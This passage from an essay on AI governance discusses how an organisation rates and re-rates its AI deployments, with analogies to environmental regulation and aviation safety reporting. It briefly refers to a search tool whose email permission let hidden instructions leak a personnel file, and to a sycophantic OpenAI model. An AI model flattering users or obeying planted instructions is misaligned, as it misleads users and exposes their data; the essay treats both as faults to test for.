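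The Commission can also change the rules behind the ratings. It can add a use to the high-risk list if the use falls within an area the list already covers and is at least as risky as the uses already there. Past harm is one of the factors it must consider. It can remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk. It can also delete one of the four conditions that let providers exempt their systems, if reliable evidence shows that this is necessary to protect people. All of these changes depend on someone collecting evidence about exempt systems, including those whose providers report nothing.

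### Chasing the last incident

After the personnel file leaks, managers will probably want to test every tool that can send email. Some of this testing is sensible, but the updated estimate of about ten other under-rated deployments covers dangers of every kind, not only those involving email. If the organisation used 40 of its 60 evaluations on email tools, the remaining 20 would go to its high-rated deployments, leaving none for the medium tier. It could instead set a limit on this extra testing in advance, such as ten evaluations over three months, and continue its random screens.

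OpenAI's response had the same risk. A sycophancy test will help catch the next sycophantic model, but the next serious fault may be something else. Letting testers' impressions block a launch could catch a wider range of problems, including ones nobody has written a test for yet. It will also cause more false alarms, since experienced testers can dislike a harmless change in tone.

### Punishing the people who report

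In Harrington's model, the regulator learns about violations from its own inspections. An organisation often learns about AI incidents from the tools' owners, and a penalty can discourage them from reporting. If reporting a near miss automatically moves a tool to the high tier and adds three weeks of paperwork, many owners won't report it. Reported incidents would then fall, and managers might mistake this for an improvement.

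American aviation deals with this by separating reports from penalties. Pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The EPA also reduces penalties for firms that disclose their own violations and meet certain conditions.

An organisation cannot leave a dangerous tool in the low tier just because its owner reported an incident voluntarily. But it can have a central team do the extra paperwork after such a report, and penalise only owners who conceal incidents. The owner then loses little by reporting, and the tool still gets the testing it needs.

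### Moving ratings down

Ratings that only rise eventually stop being useful. In 1984, before Harrington, the economist Joseph Greenberg proposed a model with a third group for habitual offenders, which firms can never leave. Cason and Gangadharan note that, in theory, this greatly reduces violations. But if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator, every firm ends up in the third group and the regulator has to inspect all of them every period.

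The same would happen more slowly in the example fleet. Suppose incidents and triggers move 2% of the low tier to the high tier each year and nothing moves down. In the sixth year, the high tier would grow to about 66 deployments, more than the organisation's 60 evaluations could cover. If the deployments that moved up returned to the low tier after two years on average, the high tier would level off at about 35.

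The best reason to lower a rating is that someone has removed the danger and someone else has confirmed it. A year without incidents is weak evidence on its own. The Texas refinery returned to ordinary scrutiny after investing in better equipment. If the owner of the search tool permanently gives up the tool's email permission, staff can confirm this in minutes and may soon be able to lower the rating. If the owner instead adds a filter against hidden instructions, evaluators should test the filter before lowering the rating.

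Deployments that have never had an incident should be able to move down too. If full evaluations show that five of the 20 high-rated deployments could do little harm, lowering their ratings frees five evaluations a year for the other tiers.
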